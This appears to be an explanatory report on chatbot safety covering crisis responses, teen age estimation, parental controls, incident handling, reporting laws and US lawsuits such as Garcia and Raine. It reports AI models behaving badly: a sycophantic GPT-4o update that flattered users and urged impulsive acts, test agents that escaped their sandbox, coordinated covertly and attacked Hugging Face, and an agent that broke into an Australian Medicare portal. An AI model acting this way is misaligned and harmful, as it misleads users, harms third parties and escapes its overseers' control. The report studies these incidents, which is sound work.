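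Once a user shows signs of crisis, a chatbot has to withhold harmful detail, such as methods and quantities, for the rest of the conversation. Users can get around this by claiming to write a novel or by splitting a question into parts that seem harmless. Refusing too broadly is also dangerous. A father might ask how much fever syrup is too much because his child has just drunk the bottle, and a suicidal teenager might type the same words. A flat refusal could delay help for either of them. The chatbot can protect both by leaving out the dangerous amount and telling them to contact a poison centre or the emergency services immediately.

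For the rest of the reply, the developer can use a fixed text written by clinicians or let the model compose one. Clinicians can check a fixed text in advance, but it will seem dismissive the third time she reads it. A model can respond to what she wrote about her dog, but it may also agree that her situation is hopeless, or be so comforting that she keeps talking to it instead of phoning her sister. A good reply would be short and warm, and ask whether her sister could come over tonight.

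The chatbot should offer a user in crisis a helpline, such as 988, the American crisis line that people can call or text. It can print the number or show a button that connects her directly, which is easier for someone who is exhausted. Neither helps if the line is for the wrong country or doesn't serve her language. If she has already called and nobody helped, repeating the number is of little use, and the chatbot could instead suggest a different service, a doctor or a person she trusts.

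Bringing in a trained person can mean having the developer's staff read the conversation or transferring the user, if she agrees, to a crisis counsellor. Normally, only the counsellor can talk to her. The staff may be in another country and may not read the conversation until hours later. Transfers can fail at night, when the queue is long. If the chatbot promises that somebody will join and nobody does, she may be worse off than if it had promised nothing.

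The developer has to decide whether to contact somebody without the user's consent. For a child this could be a parent, and for an adult an emergency contact named in advance. The police can reach someone they don't know, but they need an address, and the developer may have only an email address and a rough location. Contacting a parent or emergency contact can also fail, because that person may be the one the user is afraid of.

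SB 243 and the New York and Hawaii laws do not require operators to alert anyone. Under Adam's Law, an operator faced with a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. This is less strict than Lecher's report that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

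### Estimating a user's age

Protections for children only work if the developer can tell who is a child. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and features. It switches on when users say they are between 13 and 17 or when OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*.

The age estimate uses the account's age, the times of day it is active, usage patterns, conversation topics and the user's stated age. Homework questions at four in the afternoon suggest a teenager, but they could come from a teacher. When the system isn't confident, it defaults to treating the user as a minor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's New Age Radar*.

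OpenAI can later change its estimate of a user's age and move an existing adult account into teen mode. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the user then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults have ended up in teen mode by mistake. To leave teen mode, they may have to send an official ID or a selfie video to Persona, an outside company.

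Any such system needs two published error rates, the share of minors it misses and the share of adults it restricts. Suppose that 50,000 of the hypothetical chatbot's million users are teenagers who registered as adults, and 900,000 are real adults. A system that finds 80% of those teenagers and wrongly restricts 3% of the adults would produce

50,000 × 20% = 10,000 teenagers missed

900,000 × 3% = 27,000 adults restricted

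About two in five of the users it moves into teen mode would be adults.

The 10,000 misclassified teenagers would get answers meant for adults, with no time limits or alerts to parents. The 27,000 misclassified adults would lose access to lawful material or have to give a company their identity documents, which thieves could steal. This would be especially hard on a survivor of abuse who wants to discuss it without giving her name. Failing to identify a child can do much more harm than restricting an adult, so it makes sense to accept more mistakes that restrict adults, provided that adults can get them corrected quickly and prove their age without an ID.

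Under Adam's Law, operators will have to get age information from a phone's operating system or an app store, or else apply the children's protections to everyone. The second option avoids age checks, but the two-hour limit would then apply to adults too, unless the operator knew they were adults. A company can also exclude minors, as the companion service Character.AI did in November 2025 for open-ended conversations, but it still has to identify those who lie about their age.

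### What parental controls do

Once a parent and a teenager link their ChatGPT accounts, the parent can set quiet hours, manage some settings and receive safety notifications in what OpenAI calls "limited high-risk situations". OpenAI added notifications about eating disorders in August 2026. A teenager can't turn off the setting that reduces sensitive content.

None of this reaches a parent who never links an account or doesn't know the child has a second account. Some controls are also easy to evade. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that teenagers could leave the study hours a parent had set by deleting the "@study" prefix from a message. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families.

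OpenAI reported in October 2026 that teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and that under 2% used it for more than three hours without a break (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). The average is reassuring about most teenagers but not about the heaviest users, who could number up to 1,000 in a group of 50,000. The 2% figure also suggests that SB 243's reminder every three hours would reach very few minors.

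According to a Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网 in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), nearly half of the teenagers who saw a break reminder paused or ended the conversation within five minutes. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures work, but many of those conversations would have ended anyway. The company could measure the effect by delaying the reminder for a random group and comparing how soon each group stopped.

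### Testing ChatGPT with teenage accounts

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT in July and early August 2026, before teen mode launched, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts afterwards. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all. This comparison can show whether ChatGPT improved, though other changes OpenAI may have made in the same weeks could also explain any improvement.

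Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. But after the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute considered a referral warranted. It also fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of five severe harms. Accounts registered to adults never switched to teen mode during many days of testing, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

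The most disputed result concerns alerts to parents. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent without triggering an alert. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and wrote for 15 minutes about hurting herself. Other conversations lasted 30 minutes or an hour and also triggered no alert. The only alerts were for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the total in its title, but two in 450 isn't the alert rate, because one conversation can include several prompts and not every prompt calls for an alert.

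OpenAI replied that the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work. Alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked, and the company said most of the tests might have finished before then. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked long enough and others had not, but none had received a timely alert.

OpenAI's objection weakens the test but doesn't invalidate it. If twelve accounts had been fully active, twelve failures would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 22% of such conversations trigger alerts. With only four active accounts, the limit would be about 53%. The institute suspects that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on what a teenager has just written. But its older accounts may also have been linked for longer, so the delay could explain part of the difference.

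A better test would link every account, wait two days and then run the same conversations on new accounts and on accounts with a long history. OpenAI's explanation also means that a mother who links the accounts on the evening she finds a note in her daughter's room may get no alert until the next day, and she needs to be told this.

The institute takes money from industry, including from some companies whose products it evaluates, but says it has full editorial independence. Its results apply only to ChatGPT's own app, not to companions that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

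### Whether to alert somebody else

The case for alerts is that a person can do things a chatbot can't. A parent can sit with a child, lock away the medicines and drive to a hospital. Many suicidal crises pass within hours or days, so stepping in during one can save a life.

Critics object first to the loss of privacy. People tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, and an alert passes them on without consent. Under Adam's Law, an operator that notifies a parent about a threat must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. An alert can also endanger a child, for example if a girl writes that she wants to die because her father beats her, and the alert goes to him. Adam's Law makes an exception where notifying a parent would risk serious harm to the child, but the operator may not know about abuse at home unless the child has mentioned it.

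Police visits may frighten someone who is psychotic, and in the United States officers have shot some people in a mental health crisis during such visits. A false alarm can therefore do serious harm, and even a good two-stage screen would produce hundreds of false alarms a week among a million users.

Alerts may also stop people from confiding in the chatbot. Suppose that 100 teenagers in danger would confide in a chatbot that never alerted anyone, and that its helpline referrals would get 40 of them to real help. Suppose also that with alerts, 60% of those who still confide in it would get help. If 10 teenagers stayed silent because of the alerts, 54 would get help, but if 40 stayed silent, only 36 would. The alerts would therefore help more teenagers only if fewer than a third stayed silent. These figures are invented, and some of the silent teenagers might find help elsewhere, but much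 of the disagreement is about how many would stay silent. That number is hard to measure because developers have no record of what people decided not to write.

Therapists face a similar conflict. They usually keep what a client tells them confidential, make an exception for imminent danger and explain the exception at the start. Developers can do the same by describing the alerts when an account opens, in words that a thirteen-year-old understands. Adam's Law requires such an explanation for linked accounts and requires the operator to tell the child when it notifies a parent. Telling the child gives her a chance to hide what she was planning, but a secret alert would probably destroy her trust once she found out.

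For adults, the most defensible order is to ask for consent first, then alert a contact the person chose in advance, and call the police only if the danger is imminent, the location is known and nobody else can get there. The case for calling the police is stronger when a user threatens other people, as in the Florida State University suits, because the possible victims never agreed to bear the risk. Under any policy, the developer should ask parents and contacts a week later whether the alert was right and whether it helped, because otherwise it will know only how many alerts it sent.

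## Responding to a harm that nobody predicted

Risk registers, tests and screens deal with harms that somebody at the company has imagined. With a million weekly users, the hypothetical chatbot will eventually cause a harm they don't cover.

Suppose a chatbot's developer adds a memory feature so that people needn't repeat themselves. A father tells the chatbot that he isn't allergic to penicillin. A week later his daughter, using the same account on the family tablet, asks whether she can take the antibiotic her dentist prescribed, and the chatbot assures her that she has no allergy. In fact, she is severely allergic to penicillin. The developer's testers never saw the fault because each of their test accounts had only one user.

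### From the first report to a new test

The developer should decide before any incident who takes each step, because the first report may arrive on a Saturday night.

| Step | Who decides | On what evidence | Cost of acting too early | Cost of acting too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the signal | The safety officer on duty | One credible report of serious harm, or an unusual rise in complaints | Staff chase coincidences | Harm continues unseen |
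| Confirm it | An engineer and a subject expert, such as a pharmacist | They reproduce the fault or find it in other conversations | A hurried test wrongly clears the product | More people get hurt during the study |
| Limit the damage | The officer on duty, without a manager's approval | A plausible report and a measure that is easy to reverse | Users lose a feature for some hours | Each hour adds victims |
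| Roll back or switch off | A senior manager who can overrule the product team | A confirmed fault that smaller measures don't contain | Old faults return, and customers' products may break | Every user stays exposed |
| Tell users | Safety and legal staff together | Enough facts to state the danger and what to do | Needless alarm, then a correction | People act on wrong answers they already have |
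| Tell authorities | The head of legal affairs | Facts that probably meet a legal trigger | An unnecessary report | A fine, and others can't protect themselves |
| Find the cause | An investigator from outside the product team | Logs, and trials that undo one change at a time | The team repairs the wrong thing | The fault returns in the next update |
| Change tests and documents | Whoever keeps the risk register | A new test that the faulty version fails and the repaired one passes | The test is too narrow | Customers rely on outdated limits |

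Complaint counts are noisy. If the chatbot normally receives 20 complaints a week about health answers and suddenly receives 32, a count that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But a developer that tracks a hundred kinds of complaint should expect nearly one such jump by chance every week. The jump therefore justifies an investigation but not a rollback. A single detailed report from the daughter's dentist would be better evidence than the jump.

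The steps can also overlap, and the developer should often limit the damage before it has confirmed anything. If the 250,000 weekly health users are spread evenly over the week, about 36,000 of them ask a question each day. With the memory switched off for health questions, each might spend half a minute retyping, or 300 hours a day in total. Suppose the officer on duty thinks there is only a 10% chance that the fault is real, and that a real fault would mislead five people a day about an allergy. Waiting one day would then mislead an average of 0.5 people. Since an allergic reaction can kill, she should switch the memory off and investigate afterwards. She would need stronger evidence for a step that is harder to undo, such as a public announcement.

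Rolling back an update needs more thought because the update may also have fixed something. If it improved the chatbot's replies to suicidal users, restoring the old version would protect the daughter but put those users at risk.

A rollback also does not correct the answers people already have. The daughter may still believe that penicillin is safe for her. The developer can search for conversations in which the chatbot used its memory to answer a question about allergies, and send the account holders a message: "This chatbot may have mixed up members of your household. If it answered a question about an allergy, check with a pharmacist before taking the medicine."

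### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one such episode in unusual detail. In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, an update to its default model, GPT-4o, made the model sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as single-mindedly pursuing human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

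OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each combining many small changes that engineers had first tested separately. In post-training, several reward signals score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

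In a hypothetical example, an honest answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.6 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.4 and 0.9.

| Weight of main signal | Weight of user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.68 | 0.70 |

With the weights in the bottom row, training starts to favour flattery, although nobody chose flattery as a goal.

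The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Offline evaluations of areas such as maths, coding and personality generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. In an A/B test, which compares how different groups of users react to two versions, the small group given the new model seemed to like it. But people tend to like flattery, so their approval was poor evidence of safety.

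Only some of the experienced staff who talk to each new OpenAI model, in what the company calls "vibe checks", noticed a problem. They reported that this one "felt" slightly off. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It chose to trust the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

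OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Some users therefore had the faulty model for about five days.

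OpenAI did well to use the quick, partial remedy before the slow, complete one, but it did less well at informing users. It had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes contained too little information. Neither of the company's two accounts mentions contacting people who might have acted on the model's encouragement. Someone who quit a job that weekend because ChatGPT praised the idea would have had to find the explanation on OpenAI's website.

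The earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account added the testers' doubts and the lack of a sycophancy test, which made the company look worse but was far more useful to other developers. OpenAI promised to let problems with hallucination, deception or personality block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add a sycophancy test, let volunteers try some models early and publish the known limitations of incremental updates.

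### Unforeseeable or merely untested

OpenAI's own account suggests that the harm was foreseeable and that the company had not tested for it. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

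In negligence law, the general kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the mechanism need not be. OpenAI could therefore be negligent even if, as is plausible, nobody could have predicted how several helpful changes would combine. The company also wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. This does little to excuse it, since nobody was better placed to see how people were using ChatGPT.

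An inexpensive test could have caught the problem. Testers could describe each of 500 quarrels to the model twice, once from each person's side, and count how often it agrees with both. They would easily notice if the share rose from, say, 10% to 30%.

Even the memory fault in the invented example may have been foreseeable, because families are known to share tablets. Before a developer calls a harm unforeseeable, it should check whether a tester, researcher or customer had already raised it. If somebody had, the developer must also fix the process that allowed the warning to be ignored. In either case, it should reopen the register.

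### Late detection: the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI noticed the sycophancy within days because users could see it, but they could not see the company's internal research. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

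OpenAI's technical report on the attack lists earlier warning signs. In May, agents used an internal software store in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026). An engineer can easily mistake an outage for an ordinary fault, and will miss the warning if they only restore the server.

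Accounts differ on who discovered the attack. The technical report states that OpenAI detected the unexpected behaviour and investigated. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

OpenAI's report also concludes that the guardrails in its products would have classified the attack as unsafe. The company had disabled some safeguards during the test to measure the models' full capabilities. That is a reason to switch off refusals, but not monitors that only alert staff, because these would leave the agents' performance unchanged.

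OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the attack as a security problem, and later as the result of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The diagnosis affects the repair, because fixing the server's vulnerability would be enough if that were the whole cause, but otherwise the same model may find another vulnerability.

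California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

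OpenAI, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), says the suit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". It points to its technical report, a separate independent report and its notices to affected organisations. This reply may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but a danger that every major lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable. The warning signs in May and July weaken that defence more, because they came from the same test system. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

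California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 violations against each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, but the penalties probably matter less than the orders California seeks, which would force OpenAI to change its practices.

### Late notification: the Australian Medicare portal

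On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of earlier runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Detection therefore took at most 55 days, and OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it notified the agency. Australia's prime minister said disclosure had taken "way too long", as Kobie reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

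In Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it waited because it wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A complete report saves the recipient from following up on errors, but the agency couldn't fix the flaw until it knew about it, and two sentences in August would have been enough for it to start.

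The channel mattered as well, because OpenAI wrote to an address for tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia's staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email, so the government caused some of the delay. A developer reporting a serious incident should telephone and keep trying until a person confirms receipt. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response.

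### Which incidents developers must report

Four legal rules require AI developers to report incidents, and two of them changed in 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules that Article 73 of the AI Act depends on. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts the act's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15 days.

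| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 (most capable models) | A death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental-rights law | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; the voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days for a first report | Since August 2025 |
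| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | The same kinds of harm | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | In practice from December 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control or tampering with a model; some cases of a model deceiving its developer to evade controls | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Since January 2026 |
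| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, with California's definition of catastrophic risk | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

Summaries of SB 53 differ on one reporting trigger. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* includes loss of control that causes major property damage, while Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists only death or bodily injury, which matches the statute's wording. A developer unsure whether an incident qualifies can report it anyway, because the report needs little detail. The law, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same four items for New York, so both states expect a brief first notice rather than a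 finished investigation.

When a reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. California's begins when the developer discovers the incident. Fisher Phillips, describing New York's law before the March amendment, wrote that its 72 hours begin once the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that investigates slowly can therefore report long after an incident and still meet the deadline. If California's period had started on 12 August for the Medicare breach, OpenAI's deadline would have been 27 August, two weeks before its email.

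The deadline probably never applied, though, because nobody was injured and the damage was far from catastrophic. The attack on Hugging Face is a closer case because it may count as a model evading its developer's controls, but SB 53 requires that the model deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Constantin notes that Europe's rules may not cover the model OpenAI mainly blames, which it used only internally.

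Everyday harms to users mostly fall outside all four rules. If the father's child goes to hospital after a wrong dose, the developer of one of the most capable models may have to tell the AI Office, provided it learns of the injury and can link it to the model. California and New York would require no report, and Article 73 wouldn't apply to a general chatbot. None of the rules would require a report if the child were ill for a night and recovered, if a tenant missed a court deadline because of a wrong answer, or if a teenager gradually stopped seeing friends. The rules weren't yet in force when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, but the flattery alone wouldn't have required a report under them either.

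These rules are poor at revealing small, common harms. A hundred minor overdoses may be worse than a single serious one, yet no developer has to add them up and report the total. Drug makers in many countries must send regulators periodic summaries of side effects. Requiring similar summaries from chatbot developers would work better than changing the threshold for reporting single incidents.

The reports may not help users much. SB 53 exempts them from California's public-records law, according to the digest reproduced by Sidley, and none of the four rules requires the developer to tell the injured person.

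### Warnings after sale and models nobody can recall

Older product law can create a duty to tell users. In many American states, a seller that learns of a danger after the sale must warn customers if a reasonable seller would do so. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, sets four conditions: the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk; the people in danger can be identified and are probably unaware of the risk; the seller can reach them with a warning they can act on; and the risk is great enough to justify the effort. Some states reject the duty or limit it. German courts go further and expect manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. China's Civil Code requires producers that discover a defect to take remedial steps such as stopping sales, warning customers or recalling the product.

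These rules were developed for machines and medicines, and whether a chatbot counts as a product is a separate dispute. If the rules do apply, a hosted chatbot easily meets the American conditions. Unlike a ladder maker, the developer has the daughter's account, can see that the chatbot discussed an allergy with her, and can show her a warning the next time she opens the app.

American law rarely forces a seller to recall a product unless a regulator orders it, partly because recalls are expensive. That reasoning applies poorly to a hosted model, which the developer can replace overnight without asking customers to return anything. A developer that keeps supplying a model it knows to be faulty also seems more like a seller who keeps selling a faulty product than one who no longer controls the products it has sold.

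Once a developer publishes a downloadable model's weights, the numbers that make it work, people can copy them to their own computers and train new versions from them. The developer can post a warning, publish a repaired version and ask websites to remove the old one, but it can't repair or delete private copies and may not know who has them. Roetzer made the same point in a comment on the GPT-4o episode published by the Marketing AI Institute: "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back." A developer that plans to release weights therefore needs stronger evidence of safety beforehand, because it gives up the most effective remedy, rolling the model back.

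Downloading a model protects customers from sudden changes. The GPT-4o update reached ChatGPT's users within two days without an announcement, whereas a pharmacy that runs its own copy can test one version and keep it for years. But the pharmacy then has to carry out most of the eight steps itself. It should follow the developer's warnings, record which version it runs and make sure somebody on duty can switch the chatbot off.

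## Suing a developer in the United States

If the daughter with the penicillin allergy takes the antibiotic and ends up in hospital, she can sue the chatbot's developer. She would have to show that product liability or negligence law covers chatbots, that this one was defective or its developer careless, and that the defect or carelessness caused her injury. The developer may also argue that federal law or the Constitution bars the claim.

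A developer usually starts by asking the judge to dismiss the case. The judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim. If the case continues, the two sides exchange evidence in discovery. The developer can then ask for summary judgment, which a judge grants when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. The best-known ruling on a chatbot's alleged role in a death was on a motion to dismiss, so it did not decide whether the allegations were true.

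### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters, in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app within months, had withdrawn from his family and believed that he was in love with one of the characters.

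In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), Judge Anne Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others proceed. The defendants had argued that strict liability applies only to products and that Character.AI is a service. Conway noted that courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products, but may treat the thing that delivers them as one. In an earlier Florida case, for example, a judge accepted that Lyft's app was a product when an injured person alleged that it had distracted a driver.

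Garcia complained about the app's content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and about its design. She said the app didn't confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and didn't let users exclude indecent material. Conway held that the app was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

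Summaries often omit the second half of that sentence. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) write that the court agreed Character.AI was a product because the alleged harms stemmed from design defects, but Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* states the limit correctly. The ruling is one trial judge's reading of Florida law, which other courts are free to reject.

No higher court reviewed the ruling. Defendants in federal court have no automatic right to immediately appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a case, as the free-speech group FIRE explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, had warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

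### Where design ends and expression begins

Conway's distinction between a chatbot's design and the ideas it expresses is easy to apply to a missing age check, but users encounter much of that design only through the chatbot's words. If a model tells a paranoid man that he is right to fear his neighbours, its answer expresses an idea, but its tendency to agree with him may come from how the developer rewarded answers during training, which is a design choice. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations in Garcia "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", and a plaintiff could say the same about almost any bad answer.

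A plaintiff usually has an easier case if they can describe the defect without relying on what a particular sentence said. The daughter can, because the memory feature mixed up two members of a household. The father who received the wrong dose of fever medicine has a harder case. He can call the model's confusion of two strengths of the medicine a design fault, but the developer will answer that he is complaining about false information.

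An older case favours the developer on whether information counts as a product. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a published guide to wild mushrooms and eating poisonous ones. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software might also be treated as a product when it fails to produce its intended result. A chatbot that calculates a dose from a child's weight looks more like a chart, while one that discusses Stoic philosophy looks more like the book.

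The product label matters because a plaintiff with a strict liability claim doesn't have to prove carelessness. In *Social Media Cases* (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2023), the judge held that social media platforms were not products for this purpose, but let young users' negligence claims go ahead. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. A family that loses the argument about products can therefore still win, but it has to prove what the company knew and what a careful company would have done.

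### Raine and the San Francisco cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died at sixteen. Their amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, pleads defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, among other claims. According to Courthouse News, the parents allege that ChatGPT changed over several months from a homework assistant into a "suicide coach" and was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated whatever Adam expressed.

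In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. The Raines' lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using the product as it was programmed to work.

The case is now one of twelve against OpenAI that Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, number JCCP 5431, in *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle shared questions, but each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order initially paused every case, including theirs. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability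 Cases* (2026) notes that, of the eight cases in the original petition, five concern deaths and two concern minors. The five who died were aged 16 to 48.

MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the cases, appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. By then Microsoft was also a defendant. The group had grown to 33 cases by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that product liability law doesn't apply because ChatGPT is a service. The families answer that the company made defective design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy before safety. The Focal describes the question as still central to the litigation, and none of the reports on the coordinated cases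 mentions a ruling on it.

The most recent federal ruling on a related death, from April 2026, was procedural. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions, and his mother's estate is suing separately as part of the San Francisco group. OpenAI asked the federal judge in the son's case to dismiss or pause it because the two suits overlap. The judge refused, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, without deciding whether the allegations were true or the product defective.

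### Proving a defective design

American courts use two main tests for a defective design, and California allows both. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. California courts reserve this test for dangers that people can assess from everyday experience. Jurors can decide without an engineer's help that a homework assistant shouldn't help a teenager plan his suicide, but they may need that help to judge how reliably a screening system should catch coded messages.

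Under the risk-benefit test, a jury weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits. It considers how likely and how serious the harm was, whether a safer alternative was feasible, and how the alternative would have affected the product's cost and usefulness. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. Many other states require the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative existed.

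The San Francisco petition attacks five features of ChatGPT. The alternatives below are illustrations, not the plaintiffs' proposals.

| Feature attacked | Possible safer design | What other users could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Memory that stores intimate details | Forget them after a short time, except for signs of danger | Some continuity between conversations |
| Human-like mannerisms | A plainer tone, especially with children | Warmth that some lonely people value |
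| Agreement and flattery | Test each update for sycophancy and hold back those that fail | Very little |
| Prompts to keep talking | Stop them once a user shows signs of crisis | A few useful questions |
| Availability at all hours | Limits at night for children | Help for a teenager who has nobody else awake |

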